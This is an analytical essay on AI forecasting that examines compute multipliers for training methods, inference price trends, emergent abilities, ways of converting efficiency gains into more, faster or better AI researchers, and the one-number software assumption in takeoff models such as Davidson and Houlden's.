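Extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, so a technique worth five times more compute on one benchmark is usually worth less overall than actually having five times more compute. Averaging over benchmarks doesn't fix this. If a change is worth 100× in mathematics and 1× in writing, the average on a logarithmic scale is 10×, which understates the gain in mathematics and overstates it in writing.

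### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the most important recent example. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models. They used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match the score of o1, the first reasoning model, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The multiplier was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and of the same order on two sets of school competition mathematics, one of them the hardest part of MATH. A comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

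Ho and Berg also used this comparison to separate the effects of training and longer thinking, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. Each accounted for about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a multiplier of 10 would split into two factors of about 3.2. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, which adds to the cost of every question.

The gains were again uneven. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier four times higher on the mock AIME, a mathematics contest, than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, including tests of guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, because reinforcement learning then has a clear training signal.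 But reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended creative answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Multipliers are unreliable near the top of an S-shaped curve. On the simplest such curve, going from 97% to 99% takes about as much extra compute as going from 50% to 75%, so a couple of lucky answers can produce a huge multiplier. Ho and Berg note that a very high multiplier can also imply a "purely fictional" training run, because there isn't enough text for a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but it would probably change the curve.

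### Prices by task

The price of matching an old model falls at rates that vary just as much by task. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls all came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

Those rates cover different periods and levels of ability, but the underlying data also allows a simpler comparison. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By the end of July 2024, the cheapest model in the data that matched it on HumanEval, a programming test, cost $0.10, or 375 times less. The cheapest match on GPQA Diamond cost $0.13, nearly 290 times less, but on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the cheapest match cost $2.19, only 17 times less. Better chips and thinner profit margins can't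 explain such a large gap between tasks. Small models could apparently match GPT-4 at programming long before they could hold as much general knowledge.

Price per token ignores how many tokens a model uses, but the rate of decline still differs by task when researchers correct for that. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that the expected cost of getting one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a selection of MATH problems and 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME.

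### Sudden abilities and flat curves

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which might suggest that smaller models lacked something essential. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they didn't think this pattern was typical. Many abilities improve smoothly, and some never rise above chance in any model.

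In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right half the time, it gets about 0.1% of the answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Accuracy per token rises steadily, but a graph of correct answers stays flat at first and then shoots up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

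Other explanations also make the jumps less mysterious. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports an argument that larger models are simply better at learning from examples in the prompt and, after instruction tuning, at following instructions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow, which makes the average look flat. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that abrupt transitions are real and happen even in small models.

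Schaeffer's argument explains a good deal, but the jump still matters. A program with one wrong line in ten usually doesn't run, so the user's experience does change abruptly. The survey raises the open question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing smoothly.

An emergent ability in Wei's sense may appear suddenly, but the same method does reach it with more compute, so its multiplier is finite. Before accuracy starts to rise, however, the curve looks just like one that will never rise. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* shows this on GPQA Diamond. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score about as well as guessing, and some do worse because they misunderstand the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. An analyst with data from only the smaller models would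 have concluded that no amount of compute helps, and would have given an infinite multiplier to any technique that added 12 points. With data from the larger models too, the analyst would have given it a multiplier of about ten.

### How to recognise a true case

Most gains that researchers have measured are finite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks and finds a finite yearly gain. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds a finite yearly gain, using many levels of an index of intelligence tests. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares families of models from different years on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and finds a multiplier of a little over 10. If unreachable abilities were common, one might expect these calculations to fail to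 give a finite number more often.

They are weaker evidence than they look, though. Scher's method finds later models that reach an old score with less compute. This saving, shown in the right-hand column of the invented example, stays finite even when the old method can improve no further. Estimating how much more compute the old method would need to match a newer result usually requires extending the old curve, and the analyst's formula may guarantee a finite answer. Suppose an analyst has runs of the invented old method only between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and wrongly assumes a floor of 1.9. A curve through the two end runs misses the middle run by just 0.006, but it predicts that the old method will match the new one's 10²⁴ FLOP result with about 1,500 times more compute. In fact, the old method will never match that result.

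A larger run would expose the mistake, because at 10²⁴ FLOP the analyst's curve predicts a loss of 2.42 for the old method and the true loss is 2.50. So the most convincing evidence for an unreachable ability would be a series of old-method models that fall further behind such a prediction as they grow and level off below the new method's result. The researchers would have to retune the settings and increase the training data as the models grow, since otherwise bad settings or a shortage of text might explain the gap. They would also have to give both methods the same tools, help with question formats and inference budget.

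The choice of score matters too. Zero correct answers in 1,000 independent attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.3%. Davidson and colleagues give an example from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. A model with 300 million weights and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion weights and a thousand attempts. The small model could find many of those solutions, but only in a tiny fraction of its attempts. The probability a model assigns to a correct answer is a better measure than the number of successes, because it can show progress long before the first success. If that probability also stopped rising under the old method but kept rising under the new one, the case for a real ceiling would be strong. An explanation of what the old method lacks, as obvious as the missing robot, would strengthen it further.

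## Turning training gains into more, faster or better AI workers

Forecasts of AI that speeds up AI research need to convert effective compute into research work. Suppose a laboratory's AI models already do its research, and someone finds a training method with a compute multiplier of ten. The laboratory could train a smaller model that is as capable as the old one, then use it to run more copies or to get each answer sooner. Or it could spend its usual training budget on a more capable model.

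These options resemble three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

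The guide also explains why having ten times as many people is less useful than working ten times faster. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run all three could do the same things, but that doesn't help much with forecasting a particular year.

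### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often get the same performance by spending more on training and less on running the model, or the reverse. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far several techniques can push this trade. Ege Erdil lists their estimates in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. As multiples, they are:

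| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining (a smaller model and more text) | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning (deleting weights that matter little) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search (looking ahead through possible moves) | 40× | 40× |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Many attempts, answers expensive to check | 10× | 28× |

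A developer can overtrain a model, using up to 16 times more training compute to cut inference compute up to fivefold. A model can also match one that had ten times as much training compute by making many attempts at a task. This takes 28 times more inference compute, or less if a computer can check the answers.

Erdil simplifies this to a one-for-one trade, in which ten times more training compute replaces ten times more inference compute. A laboratory that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can then switch to 10 and 10, which cuts its total from 101 to 20 with no loss of performance. At this rate performance depends on the product of the two amounts, and the total needed for a given performance is smallest when they are equal. More generally, if β tenfold increases in training compute replace α tenfold increases in inference compute, the laboratory should use a share α / (α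 + β) of its compute for training. If ten times more training compute replaced a hundred times more inference compute, that share would be two thirds.

OpenAI's spending seemed to fit, with about as much going to training models as to running them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, so training a model took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

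In another article, Epoch AI says that trading training compute against inference compute works only within a limited span, "often a few orders of magnitude", and that returns diminish beyond that. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a similar trade in reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. (MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) Inference compute probably rose less than 14-fold, since a model with less training compute is usually smaller and takes less compute per token.

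### Turning the whole gain into more workers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse convert training progress entirely into more AI workers. They estimate that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. They assume this growth cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of ten each year. The compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year.

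Their main evidence for the tenfold fall in running costs is that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better MMLU score cost about $0.04. But that price drop includes the effect of cheaper chips. When Gundlach and colleagues excluded that effect, they estimated a fall of only about threefold a year.

A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own paper also implies a lower rate. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model half the size trains on half the text, so it needs a quarter of the training compute. By this reasoning, a fourfold gain in training efficiency only halves the compute needed to run a model. A tenfold gain would divide it by √10, or about 3.2, and the number of workers would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Over ten years, the number would grow about a billion-fold instead of nearly 100 trillion-fold.

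Both rates can hold for a while. A laboratory that matches its old model's ability with 3.2 times fewer weights has used only a tenth of its training compute budget. It can use the rest to overtrain an even smaller model. If overtraining reduced inference compute at a steady rate across the range in the table, ten times more training compute would cut inference compute by another factor of 3.8, for a total of about 12.

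But overtraining can multiply the number of copies by at most about 5. After six tenfold gains in training efficiency, a smaller model would allow 1,000 times more copies, and overtraining would raise that to at most 5,000 times. Pruning, distillation and other savings would have to supply another factor of 200 to reach the millionfold increase that a one-for-one rate implies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think their 25-fold figure probably understates the growth in research effort, because a laboratory could use the gain to make its AI workers smarter. They write that in some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than colleagues with similar brains and education. They also cite Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win over "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. And customers mostly choose models close to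 the best available, even though the abilities of older models are much cheaper.

A laboratory that can choose how to use its training gains would make more copies only if no other use produced more research, so counting copies alone should give a minimum estimate of the gain in research. This holds if the number of copies is right, but a 25-fold increase may well be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that doubling the number of AI workers doubles research effort, though they allow for duplicated work when they convert that effort into technological progress.

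### Greenblatt's exchange rate

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a mixture of all three uses in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He considers the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. His median guess is that better software alone will raise effective compute a million-fold in that year. He speculates that each tenfold gain could provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. He alternatively expresses the gain in quality as about 1.2 standard deviations. On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average is better than 84% of people.

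| | Each tenfold gain | Six tenfold gains | Greenblatt's starting point | After six gains, as he rounds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3× | 729× | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 1.25× | 3.8× | 50× human | 200× human |
| Rank | 20× better | 64 million× better | about 10th best AI researcher | about 10 million× beyond the best |
| Or SDs | +1.2 | +7.2 | 0.5 below the best | about 6 above the best |

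Multiplying copies by speed gives the amount of work. At the start, the AI systems do as much as a million excellent human researchers, and a year later as much as 4 billion far better ones. (Without the rounding it would be 2.8 billion.)

The starting speed of 50 includes more than fast computation. Greenblatt counts a factor of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for using extra compute when it helps and handing easy steps to a faster model. Multiplied together, these give 60, which he rounds down to 50.

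Rank is easy to understand up to the top of the human range, where going from 1,000th best to 100th best is a tenfold improvement. For a system that is already the best, Greenblatt imagines the next tenfold improvement as choosing the best person from ten Earths.

The two measures of quality diverge quickly beyond that point. In a profession of 2 million people, moving from the median to one SD above it improves a person's rank about threefold, while moving from four SDs to five improves it about a hundredfold. Under the rank version, the AI researcher at the end of the year is as good as the best from ten million Earths. The SD version puts the same system about 11 SDs above the median, and a bell curve would produce only one such person in roughly 10²¹ Earths. Greenblatt notes that human ability probably tops out at 7 to 9 SDs, so the comparison isn't literal. He suspects that SDs overestimate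 the speed of progress around the level of the best humans, and that rank underestimates it above that level.

### Evidence for the rate

The figure of 1.2 SDs comes from a few rough comparisons. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2 SDs, or 0.8 to 1.2 per tenfold increase in effective compute. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 also each added about one SD in competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics contest, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times more compute than o1.

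Two other comparisons give much higher numbers. People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 successive increases of 12%, so if brain volume corresponds to training compute, a tenfold gain would add 6 SDs. Greenblatt gives a range of 2 to 6 SDs, depending on how one matches brains to models. He reasonably puts little weight on this estimate, because it extrapolates a weak correlation from 12% differences to a tenfold one, and because age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ.

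The other comparison is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best. That suggests around 4 SDs for each tenfold increase in compute. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead during a game.

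Greenblatt also estimates the gain without using exams. His million-fold gain is about five years of progress at the old rate. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a laboratory's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. Five more years would then add 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 in the table. But in another of his examples the same gap takes the equivalent of three years, in which case five more years would add only 5 SDs.

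The exam results support the gain in quality better than they support all the claimed gains together. GPT-4 cost about 20 times more per token than GPT-3.5 at release, so the extra SD came with far fewer copies for the same money. If a better algorithm had produced the improvement instead of a larger training run, the running cost might have stayed the same but would not have fallen threefold.

Greenblatt answers that many advances cut costs or raise speed without making models more capable. OpenAI's better kernels and speculative decoding, for example, let the same chips run more copies without raising effective compute. A laboratory therefore gets some of each kind of improvement. He guesses that a laboratory that put all its effort into quality would gain only 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per tenfold gain instead of 1.2. On this view, the extra copies accompany the gain in effective compute but don't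 result from it.

Greenblatt calls his post more speculative and confusing than usual. He also warns that extra ability may stop helping in some fields. The best AI researchers seem to be much more productive than the median ones, which suggests that extra ability keeps helping within the human range, but nobody has any data on a researcher 6 standard deviations better than the best human.

### How far speed can go

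To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Splitting the model across several chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. In a simplified version of the calculation, a token produced at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much as the cheapest possible token. Spending more than that on the same kind of chip does not increase the speed.

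Smaller models have a moderately higher top speed. For a large model spread over many chips, cutting the number of weights tenfold while keeping the same number of layers slightly more than doubles the top speed. Cutting them threefold multiplies it by at least 1.4, so Greenblatt's factor of 1.25 looks achievable.

Some customers already pay for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Willison (2026) reported that it cost six times the normal price per token when it launched in February 2026. Since May, it has cost only double for newer models, according to claudefa.st, an unofficial user guide.

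On a fixed budget, paying double halves the number of tokens a customer can buy. Each copy also uses them 2.5 times faster, so only a fifth as many copies can run at once. At the February price, only a fifteenth as many could. These prices include whatever profit Anthropic makes, but they show that the exchange rate between copies and speed can change threefold in a few months.

### How far copies can go

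More copies can make up for lower quality when a computer can check the answers. In that case, the table of trades shows that a million times more inference compute replaces a thousand times more training compute. When the answers are hard to check, the trade stops after a 28-fold increase in inference compute.

METR (2026) found a limit of this kind in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. METR gave AI agents budgets of more than $10,000 and compared their progress with that of human contestants, whose work costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, while the apparent gains of two older models disappeared on retesting. The agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from zero to about $3,000 depending on the model.

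An agent that beats a human at $1,000 can't simply be run twice for twice the improvement. METR's explanation is that the agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, another run would add little. Running a hundred copies would have the same problem. The human estimate is uncertain, and the test covers one small contest with models from before July 2026. METR expects agents to eventually keep up with people at any budget.

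For these reasons, a laboratory would probably want a mixture of more, faster and better AI workers. Greenblatt expects it to keep many copies of weaker models that use less compute, because some work is easy to divide and doesn't need much intelligence. The laboratory would also need shorter training runs to fit several generations of models into a year, which favours smaller and faster models.

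### What a million-fold gain could mean

Starting from Greenblatt's million researchers, the conversions give very different results for the same rise in effective compute:

| Conversion | Work after a million-fold gain, in human researchers | Quality of each |
|---|---|---|
| All copies, one-for-one | 1 trillion | unchanged |
| All copies, square-root rate | 1 billion | unchanged |
| Greenblatt's mixture | 4 billion | 7.2 SDs higher |

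The first and third rows could be different choices by the same laboratory, which would be giving up a factor of 250 in quantity for better researchers. The second and third rows can't be explained this way, because Greenblatt's laboratory ends up with more workers than the square-root rate allows and also with much better ones. He must be assuming that a tenfold gain in effective compute comes with larger savings in running costs than that rate includes. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a million-fold gain but disagree about how much research it would produce and how a laboratory would divide the gain between copies, speed and quality.

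## Takeoff models that use one number for software

Models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up their own development, use this kind of conversion in a feedback loop. Better software gives a laboratory more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further, even if the laboratory buys no more chips. Most of these models describe the state of the software with a single number, so they have to use the same unit for making AI researchers cheaper to run and for making them more capable.

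### A loop with only copies in it

The simplest version has no capability gains. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs.

Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 2 papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs 6 papers, which two AIs write in 3 months, and the third needs 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months. This acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. It happens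 when the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs then grows faster than the work.

### The growth equation

The general version is an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because the researchers get in each other's way.

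The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995 to explain why economic growth had not sped up even though the number of researchers had risen enormously. Such a model counts researchers in interchangeable efficiency units, so if a brilliant researcher counts as five ordinary ones, five ordinary ones can do anything the brilliant one can. This simplification was tolerable for a whole economy, where the mix of talent changes slowly.

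To close the loop, suppose AI does all the research and effort is proportional to the quality of the software, so that E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate becomes

k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate of A rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. If r is 1, growth stays exponential. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the papers' example, λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

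The same r is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so analysts can estimate r from years when people did all the research.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect of r by supposing that the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which they think may be similar to recent growth from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Taken literally, the equation makes software infinitely good after 81 days, so r must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits.

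### What the number has measured

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy built its model around effective compute. In this framework, which Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains, AI abilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. The model divides AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Epoch AI coded the model and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The model's software number is a multiplier on training compute, and it has no separate quantity for research judgment, such as knowing which experiment is worth running.

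With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. More recent data move that prediction up to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a newer model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Eth and Davidson used a different unit for software. They considered only the period after AI has taken over all the research, with the stock of chips fixed, and counted software as having doubled whenever an improvement raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. A model with better ideas therefore counts as some number of extra copies, and research judgment again has no variable of its own. They admit that the unit is "murkier" before full automation. Their best guess for r is between 0.5 and 2, and they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant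 and nobody intervenes.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* keeps the same unit but makes the conversion explicit. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies, so if training efficiency doubles every six months, software doubles every three months in their units. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings instead of two, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

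They also add experiment compute, which stays fixed. Research effort becomes

E = L^α × C^(1−α),

where L is AI labour, C is experiment compute and α is the weight on labour. Labour is proportional to software, so growth accelerates if λα is greater than β. Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which gives an r of 1.2. They make r fall steadily with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling.

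In their simulations, AI has about a 60% chance of making at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of making at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with half of the progress coming from software and half from compute.

Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Even without further acceleration, the median speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in one year, which would count as four years of overall progress. The median values of λ, α and β shorten each doubling by only about 3% at first, and the effect fades as r falls. A reader who rejects the later acceleration could therefore still accept the forecast of three years of progress in one, but ten years in one would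 require software progress to average 20 times its recent pace.

### Research taste as a separate variable

The AI Futures Project objects that parallel workers are "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The project's model represents taste separately from coding. Automated coders let a laboratory run experiments faster, until it runs short of compute for them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep helping when the laboratory can't run more of them.

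The model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments to get research effort, and puts this into the same growth equation. With the median settings, taste alone couldn't sustain an acceleration without further help from coding or extra chips, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

Including taste allows two laboratories with equally fast coders to differ in judgment. But taste and coding both depend on effective compute in the model, so it has no natural way to represent a training method that improves only one of them.

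The group's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) calls the idea of training compute "as a single scalar that determines capability" "increasingly fraught". The project's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, by default. The model still calculates that index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so the scale is more familiar to users but doesn't add a second quantity. The update also makes the model simulate training runs explicitly, which slows takeoff somewhat because a laboratory has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method.

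### Two meanings of A

Chan and colleagues examine the step E = kA directly by considering two extreme cases.

In one case, every improvement is a gain in inference efficiency, and A measures that efficiency. Labour then grows in proportion to A by arithmetic, as in the example of the papers.

In the other case, every improvement is a gain in training efficiency, which the laboratory uses to train a more capable model with the same compute, and the number of copies does not increase. Labour is proportional to A only if the new model's greater ability is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". They make it, and both cases then lead to the same condition, r > 1.

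They then work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times faster, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the nine together take

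4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 4.5 months is an estimate for training efficiency, and the estimates of λ and β also use training efficiency. The example therefore belongs to the case that needs the questionable assumption. Its importance is easy to test by letting each doubling of A produce m doublings of research labour instead of exactly one. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(mλ−β), and the same figures give:

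| Doublings of labour per doubling of A (m) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | never, because progress slows down |
| 1 | 0.76 | about 17 months |
| 2 | 0.29 | about 6 months |

None of these values is far-fetched. A laboratory that used better training only to run more copies would have an m of 0.5, the square-root rate that follows from the Chinchilla recipe. Davidson and Houlden's conversion corresponds to an m of 2. With these values of λ and β, the explosion occurs only if m is above 0.72.

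The λ of 1.40 is also strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they never duplicated each other's work, although Chan and colleagues list duplication among the forces that should slow an explosion. Davidson and Houlden say their best evidence is about the ratio r, not the separate exponents, but r determines only whether progress accelerates. Although the two papers' values of r are similar, at about 1.4 and 1.2, the exponent that governs acceleration is 0.39 in one and 0.05 in the other. Chan and colleagues' example is more cautious than Davidson and Houlden's in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from full automation.

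### Why one number may be good enough

A model with one software number has few parameters, so it is easy to see what drives its answer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies further than the AI Futures Project does, using one number for software efficiency and not distinguishing research taste from engineering. METR found that the larger model's conclusions were "fairly robust to simplifications". This is good evidence that one number can help predict when AI will automate research, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. METR's researcher treats the simpler model as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff, because it leaves taste out.

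The available data also give little reason to add parameters. METR expects software efficiency to rise by somewhere between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035 at current rates of progress. A model that splits such an uncertain quantity in two needs a separate rate of return for each part and a way to combine them. There are no better data for estimating these, so the more detailed model could easily be less accurate.

 

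The best argument for a common unit is that developers can choose how to use a gain. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory that makes training 30 times more efficient can use a factor of 3 to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of 10 to train a bigger model. A sensible laboratory would adjust the split until a small further gain would help its research equally in either use. An analyst could then take either use as the unit.

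The trade works less well in the other direction, when a laboratory uses savings from running models to train better ones. Suppose a laboratory uses half its chips to run models and finds a trick that cuts the compute needed to run them by a factor of ten without improving training. If it keeps the same number of AI workers, it can move 45% of all its chips to training, which raises its training compute 1.9-fold. If it runs more copies instead, it gets ten times as many workers.

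Davidson and Houlden checked whether their result depends on converting capability gains into copies. When they counted only savings in running costs, they estimated r at about 1 to 2, so acceleration still looked fairly likely. This makes the possibility of an explosion more credible, but it doesn't support any particular speed.

### What the equation leaves out

Suppose one laboratory has a million ordinary AI researchers and another has a thousand brilliant ones, and both have the same A. The equation predicts the same future for both. Chan and colleagues doubt this, because a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If they can't, capability gains add more to research than the proportional assumption allows, and a laboratory that only makes its models cheaper could stall while A keeps rising. Models with separate quantities for efficiency and capability are meant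 to capture this difference.

Speed causes a similar problem. When Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial jump from automation, they assume that having 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.8 times, while having researchers who think 30 times faster would speed it up 5.5 times. With their values, it would take about 290 times as many copies to match a 30-fold gain in speed. Once the simulation starts, however, all improvements go into one software number measured in copies, and no one can tell from it how many copies there are or how fast they think.

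Some software gains also take effect sooner than others. A laboratory can install a faster kernel and have more AI labour the same day, but a better pre-training method may require a training run of several months before it improves any AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which some software gains go towards shorter training runs, and their results hardly changed. That version still treats every gain as requiring retraining, so it can't distinguish a laboratory that can use many gains immediately from one that has to wait for its next model.

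Davidson and Houlden represent AI's abilities with an "abstract scalar" for how good the systems are at AI research. Their model would produce the same curve whether a thousandfold rise in software came with great skill at biology or almost none.

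## How mixed measures bias estimates of the returns to software research

In takeoff models, software progress speeds up by itself if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Researchers estimate r from the same mixed measures of software quality that the models use. The simplest estimate divides the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research input. If software quality doubles 1.3 times while research input doubles once, r is 1.3. Reasonable estimates of both growth rates differ enough that r can fall on either side of 1.

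### Where the ratio comes from

The ratio follows from the growth equation, in which software quality A grows at the proportional rate E^λ / A^β when research effort is E. If A has grown at a steady rate for years, then E^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so

λ × (growth of E) = β × (growth of A),

and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of E).

Growth rates in this calculation are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Doubling every year is 0.69 log points and tripling is 1.10.

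Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call dividing software's growth rate by that of research input the naive method of estimating r, the returns to software research, and recommend it only for rough calculations. It can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Suppose the true r is 1.28 and research staff have long grown by 0.43 log points a year, so software has grown by 0.55. Staff growth then rises to 0.86. At first software still grows by 0.55, because its growth depends on the number of researchers, not on how fast that number is rising. Dividing 0.55 by 0.86 gives an r of 0.64, half the true value.

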